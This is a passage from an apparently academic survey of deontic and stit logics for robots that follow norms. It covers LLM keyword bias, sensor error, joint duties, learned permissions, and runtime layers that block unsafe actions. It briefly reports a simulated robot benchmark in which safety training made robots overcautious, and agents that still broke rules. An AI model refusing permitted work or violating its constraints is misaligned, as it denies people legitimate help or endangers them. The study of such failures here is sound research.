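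Other methods extract norms from contracts and laws, a job that many designers would now give to a language model. Park, Lee and Choi (2025) found in *Deontological Keyword Bias* that words such as "must" and "should" strongly affect what these models class as obligations. They used 445 everyday sentences that express no duty. GPT-4o classed 2% of them as obligations, and 98% after the researchers added such a word. Averaged over the models, "must" had the largest effect (86% classed as obligations) and "have to" the smallest (64%).

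People also react to these words, but less. On a scale from 0 to 5, their ratings of everyday sentences rose from 1.9 to 3.3, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.1 to 4.9. Missing a duty may be a worse error for a supervisor than seeing one that isn't there. In a dataset about duties, GPT-4o recognised only 6% of the sentences that contained none of these words. A model that reads a rulebook could therefore treat advice as binding and miss a duty stated without such a word.

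The effect persisted when Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence was an obligation or required compliance in all cases. In the main prompt, they had asked whether it was "deontic", which a sentence with "must" arguably is. Worked examples combined with reasoning reduced the effect. The models all date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. A designer can check this easily by adding and removing "must" in a sample of the rules.

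### Rules and stit logics compared

Rule languages handle exceptions better than DAU does. A designer can write an exception as one added line in a rule language, whereas in DAU the designer has to find values for histories that produce the exception without other effects.

They also handle conflicts better. Horty's logic can't represent a conflict between one agent's duties. In defeasible deontic logic, the rule with priority overrides the other, and if neither has priority, the prover derives neither duty. This is logically safe but can hide a mistake, since the supervisor lets the agent do either thing without a warning. Neufeld points out another drawback, that an overridden rule carries no penalty. Having no penalty is reasonable for a parent who speeds to hospital with a dying child, but less so for an agent whose own earlier choices created the conflict. Weak constraints do penalize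 violating the overridden rule.

Stit has the advantage when the outcome depends on other agents. The supervisor applies rules to facts about the present state and has no model of what other agents might do. Hatschka and colleagues therefore had to list by hand the positions in which a scared ghost was one or two steps away, and ban every move from there that could end with Pac-Man eating it. In stit terms, they worked out which actions guarantee that he eats no ghost, and a stit model checker would do that from the model. They concede that duties to maintain a condition are awkward to express in their language. Their example, "See to it that the child stays dry", has the form of a stit formula, and it may require keeping the child indoors before it rains.

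At the blind corner, though, the rule "wait unless the way is clear" gives the sensible answer that the dominance ought does not give, because the designer has already done the reasoning and built the result into the rule.

That rule also handles ignorance if the program treats "not known to be clear" as a reason to wait. Answer-set programs can do this because they can test whether a fact is missing. If the designer instead writes "wait if there is a person", the program treats a person the sensors miss as absent. Neither Viennese supervisor has an operator for knowledge, so neither can distinguish an undetected person from an absent one or represent what a pedestrian knows about the robot.

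Rules have a clear advantage in speed. The supervisors ran on ordinary laptops at every move of thousands of games, whereas Lyon and van Berkel had not yet implemented their algorithm for the dominance ought.

### What the games leave out

Pac-Man's supervisor receives the exact position of every ghost, so the experiments don't test what happens when a sensor misses one. A ghost moves at most one cell at a time, so a programmer can list all the dangerous positions. People change speed and react to the machine, whereas a ghost that moves at random doesn't step aside for Pac-Man or expect him to give way.

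Pac-Man loses a point for standing still, while a car that stops in a junction may cause an accident. The rulebooks are also tiny compared with a highway code. In the large maze, even the best combination of training and filter let Pac-Man eat a ghost in roughly one game in fifty, a rate that nobody would accept for collisions with pedestrians. An agent that learns from penalties has to break rules to learn, so a robot would have to do this part of its training in a simulator, with simulated people who behave enough like real ones.

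## Robots and people in the same physical space

Unlike Pac-Man, a robot in a hospital corridor takes up physical space, has sensors that make errors, and is near people who react to what it does. Each of these differences affects what the robot can ensure, and so what it can have a duty to ensure.

### One doorway and two bodies

Suppose a robot and a person are heading for a doorway that is too narrow for both. There are three possible histories: the robot passes, the person passes, or both stay. They do not both pass in any history. The independence of agents requires every combination of the agents' choices to be possible, so the robot and the person cannot each have "pass" as a choice. Sergot (2021) uses a similar example in *Actual Cause and Chancy Causation in stit* to show how independence can fail.

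Sergot calls independence a technical requirement that is easy to avoid, and reports two reasons for keeping it. Ming Xu holds that an option is real only if carrying it out is exclusively up to the agent. Belnap and Perloff hold that one agent's options can depend on another agent's choice only if that choice came earlier.

Another reason comes from deontic logic, where the dominance ought can give conflicting duties without independence. Let a history be worth 1 if either the robot or the person passes and 0 if both stay. If the person stays, the robot does better by passing. If the person passes, the robot's action "pass" contains no history to compare, so by definition it counts as no worse than staying. Passing therefore dominates, and the robot ought to pass. By the same reasoning, so ought the person. They cannot both pass, and independence would have ruled out this conflict between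 their duties.

The usual repair is to treat choices as attempts. Each party can try to pass or hold back, and all four combinations are possible:

| | Person tries | Person holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot tries** | They jam, or one gets through | Robot gets through |
| **Robot holds back** | Person gets through | Nobody gets through |

Independence now holds, but the robot can ensure much less. Trying to go through the door does not guarantee that it gets through, because the person may try too. Since "ought" implies "can", a robot carrying a defibrillator has no duty to get through the door, however urgent the call. A designer can give it a duty to try, but the robot would fulfil that duty even if it tried and got stuck. A test therefore has to check both whether the robot did its duty and whether the patient got the defibrillator.

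If a jam is worse than a short delay, neither trying nor holding back dominates, as at the blind corner. The repair makes the model consistent but does not determine who should go first.

When the robot tries and the person holds back, the robot gets through, but it does not *see to it* that it gets through. Sergot proposes a weaker sense of responsibility that fits better. An agent is responsible for an outcome if the outcome occurs and the agent could have ruled it out by acting differently, with everyone else's choices held fixed. The robot could have held back, so it is responsible for getting through. This sense also covers McNamara's gunman, who could have ruled out the hit by not firing.

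An attempt can fail, for instance if a wheel slips. Broersen and Meyer (2014), in *Action, Failure and Free Will Choice in Stit Logic*, argue that separating choosing from acting and failing requires operators for what the agent knows. For a robot, engineers can take the choice to be the command sent to the motors, and they can log every command. They have no such log for a person, so anyone reconstructing an accident has to guess from camera footage of the person's movements what the person was trying to do.

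### Reactions within a single step

Attempts are independent only if nobody has time to react to anybody else. Sergot gives an example in which someone does react. A man on a high building may jump, and an onlooker may scream, but only if he jumps. A one-step model of this has no history with a scream but no jump. The man therefore dies on every history where the onlooker screams, and in the dstit sense the onlooker sees to it that he dies. The same model would also fit a story in which the scream startles him into jumping.

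Putting the jump and the scream at separate moments solves the problem. By the time the onlooker screams, the death is already settled, so the onlooker does not see to it. An accident log with one entry per second can have the same defect as the one-step model. If a robot swerved and a pedestrian stepped sideways in the same second, the log does not show who was reacting to whom.

Shorter time steps help, but they make models larger. Two agents with two options each produce four combinations per step and more than a million histories after ten steps. Sergot doubts that shorter steps are always the answer, because modellers sometimes have good reason to treat a sequence of actions as simultaneous, and thinks independence is unwanted in those cases. This approach may be acceptable for describing what happened, but the doorway example shows that it is risky for working out duties.

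### Measuring "too close"

Most stit logics do not represent locations. Broersen (2018) adds them in *Agents necessitating effects in newtonian time and space*, partly with robots in mind. Formulas are true at a location as well as at a moment and history, so "it is safe" can be true at one end of a corridor and false at the other. The logic also distinguishes an agent's powers, which it takes everywhere, from the opportunities that a location offers to any agent. An agent's actual abilities depend on both. A robot at a blocked doorway still has the power to roll forward, but the doorway offers no opportunity to use that power.

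Broersen treats locations as points without distances between them, which is enough for his purpose. But a rule such as "never come within 50 cm of a person" needs a distance, which a program has to compute from sensor data. Suppose the sensor's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 cm. If the sensor reads 60 cm and the robot has no other information, there is about a 16% chance the person is closer than 50 cm. If the person is that close, a proof that the robot may proceed would rest on a false premise.

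"Reckless" is harder, because it usually depends on speeds as well. In the earlier RSS example, both cars travel at 20 metres per second and the safe gap is about 40 metres. If the front car is actually travelling at 18, the safe gap is about 45. A rear car that overestimates the front car's speed by 2 metres per second will therefore leave a gap nearly five metres too short, even if it measures the gap perfectly.

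Sensor error also affects what a robot can know. We can treat two situations as indistinguishable if the sensor gives the same reading in both. If errors never exceed 10 cm, a reading of 65 cm lets the robot know that the person is at least 55 cm away. But if errors follow a normal distribution, they have no maximum, so the robot would never know that anybody was outside the limit. By the recklessness formula, it would then commit a violation whenever it moved. Engineers therefore have to choose a maximum error and accept that the sensor's error will occasionally exceed it.

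In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) measured how much these errors matter. In their simulation, which includes no people, a robot arm pushes a 9 cm cube across a grid of nine cells, each 13.3 cm wide. The laws, written in defeasible deontic logic, forbid the centre cell unless a sign is green. A world model, a neural network that predicts the result of an action, estimates where each push would leave the cube. The planner uses that estimate to discard any push that the laws forbid.

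In 400 runs, this agent kept the whole cube out of forbidden cells 64.7% of the time, 5.9 times as often as an agent that ignored the laws. When the same planner, under the same laws, used the cube's true position instead of estimates, the figure rose to 93%, so perception errors account for about 28 percentage points of the failure rate. Reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 12.5 seconds per action for planning.

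The average prediction error was only 3.1 cm, but a planner that looks for the shortest legal route often chooses one that just misses the forbidden cell, so even a small error can make the cube break the law. Enlarging the cube's assumed outline by 4 cm raised compliance to 88.7%, and the cube also reached its goal more often.

No margin would have covered the worst errors, because one action in a hundred had an error of at least 19 cm and even the outermost corner of the grid is less than 19 cm from the centre cell. A planner that allowed for an error that large could not be sure that a cube anywhere on the grid was outside the centre cell.

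Errors also created duties that should not have existed. One law requires the robot to push the cube out of the centre cell if the cube gets in. This duty arose 129 times, and in 68 of them the cube was not there. Similarly, a robot in a corridor that wrongly believes it is blocking somebody may move aside into another person.

Even if a robot perceives its surroundings perfectly, the rule it must follow can still be ambiguous. Waldner and colleagues rescored the same 400 runs under different readings of "the cube must not be in the centre cell". The agent complied in 65.5% of runs if the rule covers the whole cube throughout its movement, 94.8% if it covers only the cube's midpoint, and 97.8% if it covers the midpoint only when the cube is at rest. All three readings are faithful to the sentence. "Keep 50 cm from people" is also ambiguous, since the distance could be measured from the robot's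 base or its outstretched arm. Waldner and colleagues propose that lawmakers publish each rule with the measurement they intend, which would at least let others inspect the engineer's choice.

### Degrees of compliance

A robot 49 cm from a person breaks a 50 cm rule, and so does a robot that knocks the person over. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, propose replacing yes-or-no verdicts with degrees. Each norm i has a number φᵢ, which is zero or more if the robot complies and otherwise falls further below zero the more serious the violation. The total deviation is

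Ψ = Σ αᵢ · max(0, −φᵢ),

where αᵢ is the weight of norm i. If the robot's controller proposes an action u₀, a filter replaces it with the action u that minimises (u − u₀)² + ηΨ(u), where η sets the strength of the correction.

The filter may change a proposed action too little to make it acceptable, although Batzorig and colleagues describe it as departing from the action only as far as is needed. Suppose the speed limit near people is 1 metre per second, the controller proposes 1.5, and Ψ is the excess over the limit. With η = 0.4, the filter outputs 1.3, which is still too fast. It reaches the limit only if η is at least 1, or at least 2 if the controller proposes 2 metres per second. The required η grows with the excess, so no fixed η enforces the limit for every controller.

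Adding up degrees of violation can also hide a serious violation. If a robot must stay at least 50 cm from people and all deviations have equal weight, passing fifty people at 49 cm produces the same total deviation, 50 cm, as touching one person. Most people would regard these as very different.

In an experiment by Waldner and colleagues, one agent could enter the forbidden cell but incurred a penalty equivalent to 6.7 cm of progress for each violation. It reached the goal in 95.8% of runs but stayed entirely out of the cell in only 44.8%. Another agent, which discarded forbidden pushes, reached the goal in 66.2% of runs and stayed out of the cell in 65.5%. A higher penalty would presumably have improved the first agent's compliance, but someone would have had to find a suitable value.

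Degrees of violation are still useful because they give a learning algorithm more information than a verdict that changes at 50 cm, and they identify the least bad action when every action violates something. The probability bounds in EAU limit how likely a violation is but not how serious it is, so a robot among people needs both the bounds and the degrees. For contact with a person, though, a fixed limit with a margin for sensor error seems safer than a penalty. The robot can then use degrees to choose among the actions that stay within the limit.

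### Who has to act

*The logic of unwitting collective agency* (Sergot 2008) describes two agents at either end of a table with a vase on it. If one lifts its end and the other doesn't, the table tilts, and the vase falls and breaks. The agents could be a robot and a hospital porter. Neither can keep the vase safe alone, because the outcome also depends on what the other does. Together they can, by both lifting or both leaving the table where it is. So the pair has a duty to keep the vase safe, but neither member has that duty individually.

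Stit logic can identify who was involved if the vase breaks. In Sergot's 2021 work, an agent contributed to an outcome if it belonged to one of the smallest groups whose choices guaranteed that outcome. Here the only such group is the robot and the porter together, so both contributed. Both are also responsible under the weaker test, since each could have saved the vase by matching the other. Neither test determines which of them ought to have matched the other.

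Timing can turn the pair's duty into an individual one. If the porter starts lifting slowly, the robot can follow, and it alone can then keep the table level, so it has its own duty to do so. Having the robot follow is better than having the porter follow, because engineers can specify and test how quickly the robot reacts. But the duty then depends on what the robot can sense. If it cannot detect a lift before the vase starts to slide, it needs another signal, such as a countdown.

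The same approach works for collisions. Designers can look for the last moment at which the robot alone could still guarantee a safe outcome, and assign the duty at that moment. A robot that moves at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared needs 75 cm to stop, so in an open corridor that moment comes late. For the car in the highway model, that moment came before the car entered the highway, so avoiding collisions there was a group task.

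Sergot also distinguishes agents who could have complied with their norms from those who did their best but failed because of someone else. This suggests that robots have a further duty never to make compliance impossible for others. For example, a delivery robot that parks across a fire door prevents staff from keeping the exit clear, even if no rule forbids parking there.

Some philosophers would object to giving a robot any share in a joint duty. In *Robots, institutional roles and joint action* (2025), Miller holds that two agents act jointly only if each intentionally does its part for a shared end, acts on the belief that the other is doing its part, and has true beliefs about all this. He accepts that robots can do something analogous in simple tasks such as lifting furniture, but argues that existing robots cannot perform morally significant joint actions because they cannot recognise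 moral properties or act for moral reasons.

The group operator in stit logic requires none of these conditions. It applies even to a robot and a porter who have not noticed each other, as long as their combined choices guarantee the outcome. So a "group duty" in the logic is weaker than the joint responsibility of two porters. If Miller is right, the people who design and operate the robot are responsible for its half of the task, but they would still have to specify what the robot does at its end of the table.

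### Asking people what is allowed

A robot could find out what people expect by asking them. In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) tried this with Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot. They drove it by hand to ten bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens on the Penn State campus. At each one, Pepper looked around, guessed what kind of place it was, and asked up to three yes-or-no questions about what it was allowed to do there, such as talk loudly, watch or walk. The experimenter typed the answers.

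The robot Pepper learned, for instance, that it may talk loudly in a kitchen but not in a library, and that in a bathroom it may listen but not watch. It stored each permission with an interval between 0 and 1 to express uncertainty. A single "yes" sets the interval to [1, 1], which leaves no uncertainty, although later answers can change it. Six of the thirty combinations of place and action were still blank at the end because Pepper chose its questions at random.

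Pepper correctly recognised eight of the ten places, where identifying a new kind of place as new counted as correct. The experimenter corrected the mistakes. Without those corrections, a robot that mistook a library for a kitchen would conclude, by valid reasoning, that it may talk loudly there. Ayub and Wagner deferred using the learned norms to choose actions, so the study shows that a robot can collect norms but not that doing so improves its behaviour.

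Another approach is to show people two examples of behaviour, ask which is better, and fit a reward to the answers. This is difficult to use in deontic logic because comparisons are easiest to make between histories, whereas duties apply to actions. At the blind corner, people would probably prefer the history where the robot goes and the person stops to either history where the robot waits, and they would prefer all three to a collision. Dominance uses only the order of the four histories, which these answers determine, and with that order the robot has no duty to wait.

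An expected-value ought also depends on how much worse the collision is. Fitting methods usually estimate this from how consistently people choose one option over another. But nearly everybody would reject the collision whether its value was −100 or −1,000, so their choices would barely show which value is right, even though the robot's duty to wait can depend on it.

Asking people to compare risks directly, such as a short wait against a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting somebody, would be more informative. If people are indifferent between these, and the other values stay the same, the collision must have a value of about −4,000. Even so, the answers show only what people prefer. A passenger in a hurry may prefer a car that pushes in, but that doesn't make pushing in permissible.

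### Refusing a command and stopping in the middle

People near a robot also give it orders, and some orders are dangerous. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) presents a simulated benchmark in which a robot receives commands of uncertain risk. The robot can comply, ask for clarification, suggest an alternative, or refuse in one of four ways: plainly, with an explanation, with an expression of concern, or with an offer of something safer. The simulated person's trust and mood change in response. Kuzmenko and Shvai fitted these changes to a questionnaire in which participants read short scenarios and rated the robot's responses from 1 to 7.

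Participants rated refusals that offered something safer as the most trustworthy, and those that expressed concern as the most empathic. In the simulation, removing "comply" from the robot's options when the risk was high eliminated unsafe compliance. Explaining a refusal helped keep the person's trust. Training methods designed for safety made the robot more likely to be overcautious.

The formula for the robot's risk threshold seems to have the wrong sign. It raises the threshold when the person trusts the robot less, and Kuzmenko and Shvai write that this makes refusal more likely. But their simple rule-based robots refuse when the estimated risk is above the threshold, so a higher threshold makes refusal less likely.

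In one scenario, a supervisor asks the robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. By refusing, the robot ensures that it does not drop the crate, but the supervisor may then lift it alone and get hurt. Offering to fetch a dolly makes that injury less likely but doesn't rule it out. As with Jane and the candle, a robot that only refuses can fulfil a duty not to cause harm, but not a duty to ensure that no harm occurs.

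Checking a command before the robot starts may not be enough, because circumstances can change while it is moving. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) puts the checks in a separate layer of software between the program that plans the robot's actions and the robot itself. This layer approves or blocks each action and monitors it as it runs. It can also interrupt the action, attempt a recovery or hand control to a person.

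In 1,000 simulated trials, the new layer blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions. Rival systems with their own checks did equally well before an action started, but they detected none of the violations that arose during the action, while the new layer detected 61.3%. When conditions changed partway through, the new layer reduced the share of cases in which the robot carried on unsafely from 100% to 22.2%. That is a large improvement, but the remaining failures could still injure people, and a robot cannot undo an injury.

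### Tests on physical robots

There appears to be no published test of a stit-based method on a physical robot working among people. The highway car and the drone from earlier sections existed only as models. These are the studies that came closest to putting norms into a robot with a body:

| | Test bed | Size | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ayub and Wagner** | Physical Pepper robot | 10 places | The experimenter drove the robot and typed answers |
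| **Waldner and colleagues** | Simulated arm | 400 runs per agent | Nothing |
| **Qin and colleagues** | Simulation | 1,000 trials | Nothing |
| **Kuzmenko and Shvai** | Simulation and questionnaire | 7 types of simulated person | Rated written scenarios |

None of the four uses stit operators. Pepper's permissions come from a deontic logic with uncertainty, but they did not control its behaviour. The laws did control the simulated arm, and Waldner and colleagues expect further problems in moving their system to a real arm. They simplified the simulation by locking the cube's rotation, and the cube moved only when the arm pushed it. A person, by contrast, can turn, stop or step into the robot's path during the 12.5 seconds the planner takes to find its next move.
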